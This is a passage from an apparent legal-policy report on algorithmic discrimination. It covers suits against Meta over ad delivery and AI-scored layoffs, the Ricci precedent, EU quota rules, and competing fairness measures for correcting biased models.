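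In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it showed ads for-profit colleges had placed disproportionately to Black users, the pattern Imana and colleagues had found in their audit of education ads. This case bears more directly on blind delivery because Meta says it does not collect or infer race for identifiable individuals.

*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports a third case, in which Meta workers allege that AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave and that Meta used the scores to choose whom to lay off. In July 2026 the judge declined to stop the layoffs but said the claims raised serious questions. If the allegations are right, the problem resembles Deliveroo's, because a score based only on output penalises people on leave even if the tool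 has no record of why their output fell.

### Whether correcting by group is itself discrimination

A company that uses the attribute to fix unequal results may face a complaint that it treats individuals differently because of their group.

In the United States, the best precedent for this objection is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores or set different cut-offs by race or gender on employment tests. Showing a job ad to the 500 best-scoring men and the 500 best-scoring women looks like setting different cut-offs, although a prediction of who will click is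 probably not an employment test.

Trump's 2025 order argues more broadly that the threat of disparate impact claims pushes businesses to balance their results by race. The argument has some force in advertising, because the 2022 settlement set Meta numerical targets for race and gender.

The best reply is that nobody is entitled to the score a biased model would have given them, so correcting a stereotyped prediction deprives men of nothing they should have had. The Dutch Institute reasoned this way about Breeze. Defenders can also distinguish *Ricci*, where candidates had studied for an exam and the city changed the rules after seeing the results. Changing a model before it ranks anyone does not upset expectations in the same way.

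European courts might not follow the Institute. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite Weerts and colleagues, who think courts would probably treat such corrections as quotas under current case law. The Court of Justice has accepted quotas only when they break ties between candidates, allow exceptions and are proportionate to the harm. Weerts and colleagues argue that fixing an existing bias in a system should not count as positive action.

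Applying that rule requires a way to tell when a system is biased and when the correction has gone far enough. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the law does not specify how to measure discrimination in digital systems, and that plausible measures can contradict each other. Suppose 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are a good match for a job, and an ad reaches 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. Raising the women's rate to 15 per cent would give both groups the same ratio of people reached to good matches. Raising it to 30 per cent would show the ad to equal shares of men and women, which is called demographic parity, but a court might regard anything above 15 per cent as preferential treatment.

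Dutch law allows preferential treatment within limits. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rejected the policy as too broad, then approved a version restricted to disciplines where women held fewer than 35 per cent of posts.

The method of correction also affects the legal risk. Training a model with the attribute and then averaging it out is probably the safest, because two people with the same permitted inputs get the same score. Splitting a budget by race and gender is the riskiest, because the company sorts every person by group before deciding what to spend on them. Meta's system falls between the two because it adjusts bids using embeddings and group totals. The Justice Department accepted it in the 2022 settlement, but that settlement is not a ruling that the method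 is lawful.
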